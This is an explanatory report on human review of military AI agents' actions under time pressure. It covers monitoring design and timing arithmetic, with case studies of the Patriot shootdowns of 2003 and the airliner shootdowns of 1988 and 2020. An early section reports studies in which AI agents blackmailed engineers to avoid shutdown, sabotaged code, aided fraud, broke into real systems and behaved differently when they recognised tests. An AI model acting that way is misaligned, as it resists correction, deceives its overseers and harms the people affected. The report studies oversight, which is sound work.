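# Operational tempo and human review before action in military AI agents

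## What review before action is, and how much time it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how agents are usually built. A large language model plans the next step, the software around it carries out that step with a tool, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. Office agents use tools like email and databases, while military agents could use a missile launcher, a jammer (a transmitter that drowns out enemy radar or radio) or software for breaking into networks.

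One way to make a military AI agent safer is to check each consequential action before it happens. A pre-execution audit is a check that ends with a human allowing or stopping a proposed action, and it must finish before the action goes ahead. Military designers already include such checks in their plans. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval before any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems can go ahead.

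Review takes time, and armed forces compete on operational tempo, the rate at which a force detects, decides and acts. In air defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations, the moment for useful action can pass in seconds or minutes. Military AI agents are new, so much of the evidence on review under time pressure comes from older automated weapons and from crews who worked without AI. That evidence is still relevant to agents because people still do the reviewing.

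### Why check an agent's actions at all

Reviewing actions one at a time takes a lot of time and effort. People do it because testing cannot yet establish beforehand how an agent will behave.

An agent's propensity is what it tends to do when it is able to, and its affordances are what its tools, permissions and connections allow it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, makes a similar division when it discusses how people could lose control of AI systems. For that to happen, a system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and be deployed with the access and permissions to do damage. An operator can largely determine an agent's affordances from its configuration, but must infer its propensity from its behaviour because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*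 (2026) argues, researchers do not understand the insides of these models well enough to base a rigorous safety assessment on them.

Tests cannot show everything an agent might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. They add that multi-step tests cost far more than single-answer ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests and can behave differently when they do.

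Good conduct in conversation is also weak evidence about conduct with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in plain chat, and failures only in stress tests that combined ambiguity, pressure to get results and the authority to execute. A command post has much the same conditions, though the study's scenarios were deliberately hard and its violation rates are higher than routine use would give. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic attributes misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat without tool use.

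There is less evidence about weapons. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, was created because earlier safety benchmarks did not cover the rules that govern lawful military operations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran language models as agents in a simulated conflict and counted the civilian targets they selected. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 both selected civilian targets, averaging 3.47 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation respectively. Both models are old by now, so the rates themselves matter little, but the gap between them means that two units using different models on the same mission would have had quite different agents.

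The best-known laboratory evidence on AI agents' propensity to misbehave is Anthropic's 2025 case study of what it called agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later reported that models from across the industry had sometimes taken egregious actions in the study's fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The study did not show that deployed agents do this, or how often they would. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, call its scenarios few, synthetic and contrived, and Willison (2026) quotes second-hand a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". *AM-Bench* is a broader test that put ten models through 35 simulated office scenarios, 25 times each. The agent came across a threat to itself or its goals, such as a scheduled shutdown or the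 loss of a tool, and an opportunity to act badly, without the urgency of the earlier scenarios. Rates of misaligned action ran from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model exceeded 1.3% when both the threat and the opportunity were removed. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the model and the situation, and nothing in the test resembled combat. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, add four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real organisations.

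Even with propensity this uncertain, an operator can limit the harm by giving the agent fewer affordances and checking what it does with the ones it keeps. Cutting affordances takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's attention. An agent that can only draft jamming plans cannot jam an ambulance radio, whatever its tendencies. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority each time one agent hands a task to another, and requiring fresh authorisation at every privileged step. But an agent for controlling weapons is useless without some access to weapons, so it will keep a few dangerous affordances, and the operator needs to check how it uses them.

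Review has to come before the action because little can be done afterwards. In discussing the European Union's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that a kill-switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. After a missile has hit the wrong aircraft, it is impossible to return to such a state.

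### One action, from proposal to execution

An agent that watches radar tracks for an air-defence battery might classify one track as a hostile missile and propose to fire. The proposal is still only a message that lists the track, the weapon, the evidence and the deadline, and the software holds back the launch command.

In trusted monitoring, an automated monitor that people trust more than the agent screens the agent's actions and sends doubtful ones to a person. For a weapon launch, the rule might instead be that every proposal goes to a person, along with any problems the monitor flagged.

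Then the console alerts the reviewer, who may take some seconds to look up. She reads the evidence, compares it with whatever else she has (a flight plan, a transponder code, a call to a neighbouring unit), and allows or stops the shot. If she allows it, the software releases the command and the launcher fires; otherwise, the launcher stays idle and the battery keeps monitoring the track. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same sequence for civilian software, which pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes accordingly.

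Audit latency is the time from the agent's proposal to the reviewer's decision, including alerting and waiting. Reading may be a small part of it. If the reviewer is busy with another track, that delay counts too. Better evidence also adds time because someone has to read it. The Brazilian design, for example, requires each recommendation to carry a justification that the officer can trace to its data sources and weigh against the rules of engagement.

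A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it in time. If the reviewer is overloaded, the first system can fail to intercept incoming missiles because approval comes too late, and the second can make mistakes that the reviewer doesn't stop. Supervision on the loop also falls short of a pre-execution audit, since the action can go ahead without any human decision about it.

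Many air-defence weapons have an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets that meet preset criteria without a person approving each one. A person watching a weapon in that mode is on the loop at best. Automatic mode is a form of delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to a lower commander, or to a system within set limits, to act without asking each time. Under delegation, a person makes the decision when writing the limits, perhaps weeks before an engagement and with no particular target in view. United States policy on autonomous weapons has long called for human judgment over the use of force without prescribing a human in the loop.

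*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it becomes rubber-stamping at high volume. Supervision on the loop preserves speed but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk and whether it can be reversed. Firing a missile would rank near the top by these criteria, so the air-defence reviewer would still have to make the decision in little time.

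### Does the review fit?

The time budget is the time between detecting a threat or opportunity and the last moment at which acting still helps. Review fits when

detection + alert + review + execution ≤ time budget

Detection here includes the processing that turns a radar return into a proposal, and execution covers the time from the decision to the effect. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

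A radar picks up a missile 25 km away. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 83 seconds (25,000 ÷ 300). At 900 m/s, it arrives in 28 seconds. Suppose processing (including the alert) and the interceptor's flight take 25 seconds in total. That leaves the reviewer about 58 seconds for the slow missile and about 3 seconds for the fast one.

A person can check a transponder code and ask a neighbouring unit a question in 58 seconds, but 3 seconds is only enough time to press a button. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the review time by a factor of about twenty because the 25 seconds of processing and flight stay the same. Any fixed delay in the chain reduces the time left for human review.

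These figures overstate the reviewer's time because they assume the interceptor can meet the missile at the instant it arrives. If the battery has to destroy the missile 3 km out and everything else stays the same, the reviewer loses another 10 seconds against the slow missile and 3.3 seconds against the fast one. Against the fast missile, the shot would then come too late even if the reviewer approved it instantly.

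Earlier detection gives the reviewer much more time. To allow 30 seconds of review against the 900 m/s missile, ignoring the 3 km margin, the radar has to detect it at 49.5 km (900 m/s × 55 s). That is about twice the original distance and gives roughly ten times the review time. If the missile flies low, the curve of the Earth may prevent a ground-based radar from detecting it that far away. Review is usually easier to fit into planned attacks because the attacker chooses when to strike, at least until the target starts to move.

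### How many reviewers?

All of that assumed one proposal and one free reviewer. For a stream of proposals,

reviewers needed = arrival rate × review time

Reviewing thirty proposals a minute at 10 seconds each, again as an illustration, takes 300 seconds of work per minute, which keeps five reviewers busy without pause.

Five reviewers is a bare minimum, because attacks do not arrive evenly spaced. If all thirty proposals come at once, five reviewers need six 10-second rounds. The last decisions then come after 60 seconds, too late for the slow missile, which allows only 58. Ten reviewers would finish in 30 seconds. No number of reviewers helps against the fast missile, because a single 10-second review is already too long.

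A monitor that clears most proposals by itself cuts the reviewers' load in proportion. If it passes one proposal in ten to a person, three a minute remain, which one reviewer can handle in half their time. The other 27 get no human audit before execution, so any harmful action that the monitor clears will go ahead. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep people for the high-impact or irreversible ones. That is sensible in an office, but it would save reviewers much less work in an air-defence battery, where few firing decisions are low-risk or reversible.

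Reid and colleagues also want a limit on each reviewer's load. If proposals exceed it, the operator should slow the system, pause the less important agents or add people. During an attack, the enemy determines how fast proposals arrive, and the time budget rules out slowing the system. Adding people works only if they are trained and on shift before the attack starts.

The formula also wrongly treats a 10-second review as equally good at any hour. Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The task was annotation, with no lives at stake, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a command post.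 Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who oversee software agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. They connect it to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as an automated system becomes more capable, its operator's skill and awareness fade, leaving the operator least ready when the system needs a person. A reliable agent makes this worse, because a reviewer who has approved several hundred correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

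### When is review worth the wait?

A review can fit the time budget and still do more harm than good. It pays when

chance the action is harmful × chance the reviewer catches it × harm > expected loss from waiting + expected loss from wrongly blocked actions

The first factor covers both misalignment and plain error, such as mistaking an airliner for a missile. The table works through one invented case on each side of the line. The units are arbitrary, and 1,000 stands for a catastrophe: a strike that kills a building full of civilians, the shooting down of a friendly aircraft, or a missile hit on one's own ship.

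| | Planned strike, ten minutes for review | Fast missile, three seconds for review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is harmful | 2% | 1% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it | 70% | 10% |
| Harm if it goes ahead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | 14 | 1 |
| Expected loss from waiting | about 1 | about 20 |
| Expected loss from wrongly blocked actions | about 1 | about 10 |
| Does review pay? | Yes, 14 against 2 | No, 1 against 30 |

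The losses for the strike are based on an assumed 5% chance that the target leaves during the review, a 5% chance that the reviewer stops a sound strike, and a loss of 20 units for a missed target. The losses for the missile are based on the assumptions that waiting adds two percentage points to the chance that the interceptor misses and that the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of sound shots. Either failure lets through a missile that does 1,000 units of damage.

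The answers are not equally robust. If the other numbers stay fixed, the planned strike deserves review whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.3%. To skip the review, a commander would have to be confident that the agent is wrong less often than that, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. In the missile case, review is worthwhile only when the chance that the shot is a mistake exceeds about 23%. That is a lot of doubt for the middle of a war, but it may be ordinary near a busy airliner route on the first night of a crisis, when nobody is sure that an attack has begun. Even then, a three-second glance would catch only one mistake in ten, so review would be worthwhile but would give little protection.

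The catch rate is the only one of these inputs that a force can measure on its own people. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known-bad proposals into the approval stream and comparing the share that reviewers stop under working load with the share they stop when they have enough time. The harm term depends on what the agent can do, because an agent that can release only one weapon at a time can do less damage per mistake than one that can empty the magazine. The chance of harm is the hardest input to estimate, for the same reasons that testing is inconclusive.

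A commander who judges honestly from what reaches the command post will still tend to overestimate the harm caused by waiting for review and underestimate the harm that review prevents. The losses from waiting mostly fall on the commander's own force, which sees them immediately, such as when a ship is set on fire or a target escapes. When the force fires wrongly, it often harms outsiders and may learn of this days later or never.

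## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries, which are ground-based systems for shooting down aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three airmen aboard. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. Patriot's software classified targets by criteria that programmers had set beforehand, so it was not an AI agent. But its crews had to review the computer's classification of a radar track and decide in a minute or less whether it justified a launch. Parts of the American inquiries stayed classified, but American and British investigators published enough to show where this review failed.

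### How a battery fires

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a battery as consisting of launchers, a radar and a manned control station. The radar tracks objects in the air, and computers calculate each one's height, speed and path. The computers use this data to classify the object as a plane or a type of missile and to estimate where a missile will land. The results appear as icons on a screen. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

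Two soldiers run engagements from the control station, a van. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it normally gives permission to engage. In 2003 the rules also let a battery fire in self-defence.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the operator only supervises (is "on the loop"), Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, much of it working for the US Army. An early U.S. Army field manual lists a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore authorise each launch itself while the computer identified the targets.

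The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough for use against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army had great confidence in it afterward. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

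The argument for automation rested on ballistic missiles, which Hawley considers too fast and complex for a person to control each step. In 2003 the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, left the least time to respond. A battery had to detect and engage it within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which draws on the Army's history of the campaign. The crew had only part of that time to decide, because detection and classification took up the rest. The Army's historians suggested putting more senior officers in charge of batteries, which might improve a short review but would not lengthen it.

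### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado's track appeared on its screen, heading straight for the battery. The track had the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew fired after the track had met all the classification criteria, and the rules allowed self-defence.

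The battery's mode in the Tornado case is uncertain. The ministry does not name it, though it describes a crew that decided and then launched, which sounds semi-automatic. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic operation.

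Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Writers often say less than ten seconds, and a later proposal for a five-second minimum on human review cites the case. That figure goes back at least to Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, which mentions it in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles and cites no source. The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Its figure is better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it exchanged information openly with the American investigators. But Hawley's team had read the American inquiries, and the two figures may cover different intervals. For example, the minute might run from the first warning to the last safe moment, and the ten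 seconds from the final classification to the launch.

If the one-minute figure is right, the crew had as much time as the reviewer of the slow missile in the earlier example, who could check a transponder code and call a neighbouring unit. The Patriot crew could do neither properly. Its equipment for the encrypted IFF mode was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, so it might not have answered a challenge in that mode either, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at another battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a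 friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The simplest check was to wait. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also risky, because an anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery's own radar. The board's criticism of the software suggests a remedy that would not have slowed the crew down. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons might have kept the Tornado from appearing as a missile at all.

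US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board, by contrast, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, which also included Patriot's firing doctrine, crew training and rules of engagement.

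### The F-16 that fired on a battery

On 24 March an American F-16 pilot noticed that a ground radar was tracking the aircraft and fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but hurt nobody.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) is the only account that gives the battery's operating mode, but it is a brief item on a military news site and weak evidence. It reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, so there was no human review at the battery, regardless of how much time the crew might have had. On-the-loop supervision depends on the supervisor staying at the console, and mortar fire is an ordinary reason to leave it.

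The pilot also had to judge the radar before acting, and believed it was part of an enemy missile system. The obvious check would have been to consult a list of friendly battery positions or call a controller. The Defense Science Board does not report how many seconds were available or how the computer classified the F-16, so the incident cannot show whether either side had time for a better decision.

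### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, while the war was still going on, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify and select targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This in effect added a pre-execution audit to an automatic weapon.

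On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, on his way back to his aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified the battalion command post, which also classified the aircraft as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators more confident in the others.

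That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries standing close together had picked up one another's signals and matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. This is an outsider's conjecture, but if he is right, the second battery was not an independent check, because the same fault could affect both. A radar plane tracking friendly aircraft would have provided a better check, but the Defense Science Board found that the links and software needed to share such information reliably did not exist.

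The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know that or forgot it under pressure. As soon as the launchers were ready, the system fired. The battery used PAC-3 missiles, a new type that steers into its target using its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

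In the Washington Post's version, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, so a person approved a bad shot based on false information, whereas in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains how the order could go wrong, but he published it almost fourteen years after the event, so it remains uncertain which version is correct.

If Hawley is right, the second look failed because returning the launchers to ready both lifted the hold and fired the missile. A separate fire command would have given the director the decision he thought he still had. An operator who pauses an AI agent can face the same problem if lifting the pause also releases every queued action.

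Neither account gives the total time the operators had. They could still abort the missiles after launch. An Army board thought the evidence available at the time was enough to justify doing so and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

After White's death the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in practice the rule made Patriot unusable. The batteries fired nothing more during the invasion. By luck there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so nobody learned what damage the tighter rule might have allowed.

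Some accounts also mention a ban on fully automatic launchers. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* places the ban after the F/A-18 loss, along with an instruction to pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. The ban may have been a later order, or the term may loosely describe the standby rule. According to Hawley's evidence, the standby rule came before the F/A-18 loss and left automatic mode on, so it was not a ban. Commanders therefore tightened review during combat at least twice, first with the standby rule and then by withdrawing firing authority. This was easier because Iraq launched few missiles and sent up no aircraft to contest the air campaign.

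### Nine intercepts and two aircraft

Despite the losses, Patriot succeeded against ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army (2004) states that it destroyed all nine it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, added that none of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life, and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

During the 1991 war, President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with intercepting 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later put the number at no more than four of 47. The 2003 count is stronger because other sensors observed the intercepts, but it covers only the missiles that the batteries engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. Of the fourteen that Patriot did not engage, the Arms Control Association reports that four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch,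 and nine have no official explanation, though the Army implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, called the claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". These figures do not show that crews failed to engage missiles because review took too long. They also do not show how many of the nine intercepts would have succeeded in semi-automatic mode, so they cannot be used to estimate the effect of slower review.

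The American batteries carried out eleven engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. The resulting 18% error rate, which Hawley reported in 2007, alarmed the Army's air-defence command. Ten of the engagements were against tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, and one of those was a mistake. The other was against the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Eleven cases are far too few for a stable error rate, but they don't support the trust that crews placed in the anti-radiation classification.

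Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), so Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,500. A system can spare 99.995% of friendly flights and still be wrong in nearly one launch out of five when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board put that ratio at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that, with some 60 American and allied batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

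The 18% figure also changes the calculation in the earlier example of the fast missile, where review was not worthwhile. If 18% replaces the assumed 1% and the assumptions about losses stay the same, review becomes worthwhile once the reviewer catches about one mistake in seven. The earlier example assumed the reviewer would catch one in ten. No crew knew the 18% figure in March 2003, but they could have known that the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. He argued that if Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, its crews needed much more restrictive rules for firing.

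Reviewers also had a light load, with nine ballistic missile engagements in thirty days. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. Hawley objects to using the automatic mode when the attack is small and the airspace is crowded. He does not want to abolish it, because a mass attack would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and United States policy has long made an exception for supervised defensive weapons.

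### More control for operators, and better operators

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for a working encrypted IFF, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which Army analysts called electronic identification unreliable and urged more use of "procedural methods". Such procedures had not protected the Tornado, whose crew followed the published speed and height rules for returning to base, because the rules did not take account of where the Patriot batteries stood.

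Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To study the human role in the shootdowns, Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reading the inquiries, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated Patriot without working out what the operators would still have to do, or whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the warning never reached the training courses, which drilled routines. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Hawley blames the resulting automation bias more on the Army than on the crews, who did what they had been taught.

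In October 2004, the laboratory recommended that the Army rethink its automation and command arrangements so that soldiers, not the software, made the final firing decisions. It also recommended building more expert crews. The Army's board of inquiry had already concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

Adding a human decision is the easier half of this advice. The Army later tested new Patriot software with a larger command team, which was meant to take over firing from the two people in the van. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still too frequent. Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added oversight to the chain of command and was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but courses were not much longer and soldiers still left the consoles before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated system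 with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has a position to defend, but the Defense Science Board and the Army's own inquiry found much the same problems in training and control.

More time does not guarantee a better review either. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators found the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order late in those five minutes might not have saved the first jet, whose crew ejected, but another of the cruiser's missiles nearly hit a second aircraft. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators called the incident preventable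 and thought that physical and psychological strain might have left the sailors on watch less able to understand what was happening.

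## Two airliners shot down on human decisions, 1988 and 2020

In 1988 a US Navy captain mistook an airliner for an attacker and launched missiles at it, and in 2020 an Iranian missile operator did the same. The two shootdowns killed 466 people. Neither involved an AI agent. Machines tracked both aircraft, but people decided what they were and whether to shoot, whereas in at least one of the Patriot shootdowns it is uncertain whether anyone decided to fire. The airliner cases therefore test the assumption that a human decision before firing prevents errors.

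### Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once, but the crew had to identify each one.

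The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the encounter from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | just after take-off | An operator marks the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
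| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military transponder code, and the track becomes an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | Headquarters agrees to an attack at 20 miles if the ship first warns the aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
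| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the launcher |

The US military was investigating itself, without access to the wreckage or the flight recorders. The flight data are still reliable, because they contradict the accounts of the ship's own crew and because witnesses on the frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, also described the aircraft as climbing.

Captain Will Rogers had only part of the seven minutes, because he learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Most of his attention was on the gunboats. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

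### How the crew came to see a diving fighter

The F-14 label came from a single reading. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but his transponder receiver stayed on the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a reply from a parked military aircraft. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The combat system recorded only the airliner's civilian code from take-off to impact.

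The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week, but the crews rarely had to challenge one.

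Some of the crew considered whether the track was an airliner. One operator checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. An officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On *Sides*, two men identified the track as a regular airline flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

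Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because nobody had detected any fighter radar. At the airliner's speed, the delay gave him about another minute and a half, but the information he received during that time got worse. The operator who kept the tactical picture began calling out a falling altitude at every gap in the radio traffic, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on as fact. The large screens in front of the two men could not show altitude, but the adviser could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the small readout on his own console.

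A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Stress could have encouraged this, as one of the ship's guns had jammed and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation: the operator may have confused the figures for range and altitude, or others may have taken his ranges for altitudes. Because the range was falling, either mistake could have produced the same reports. The investigators never determined which explanation was correct.

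They also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the correct altitude would probably not have settled the question, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. No single reading could rule out an attack, but the captain of *Sides* followed the same aircraft and judged it harmless, partly because it emitted no fighter radar and F-14s were poor weapons against ships. He was under less pressure, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

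Crowe defended Rogers by telling reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that reasoning, the crew had to treat the aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise, so extra time protects an airliner only if somebody uses it to look for signs that the aircraft is harmless. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

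### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It expected a counterstrike and positioned mobile air-defence units around Tehran. About four hours later a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's international airport, killing all 176 people on board.

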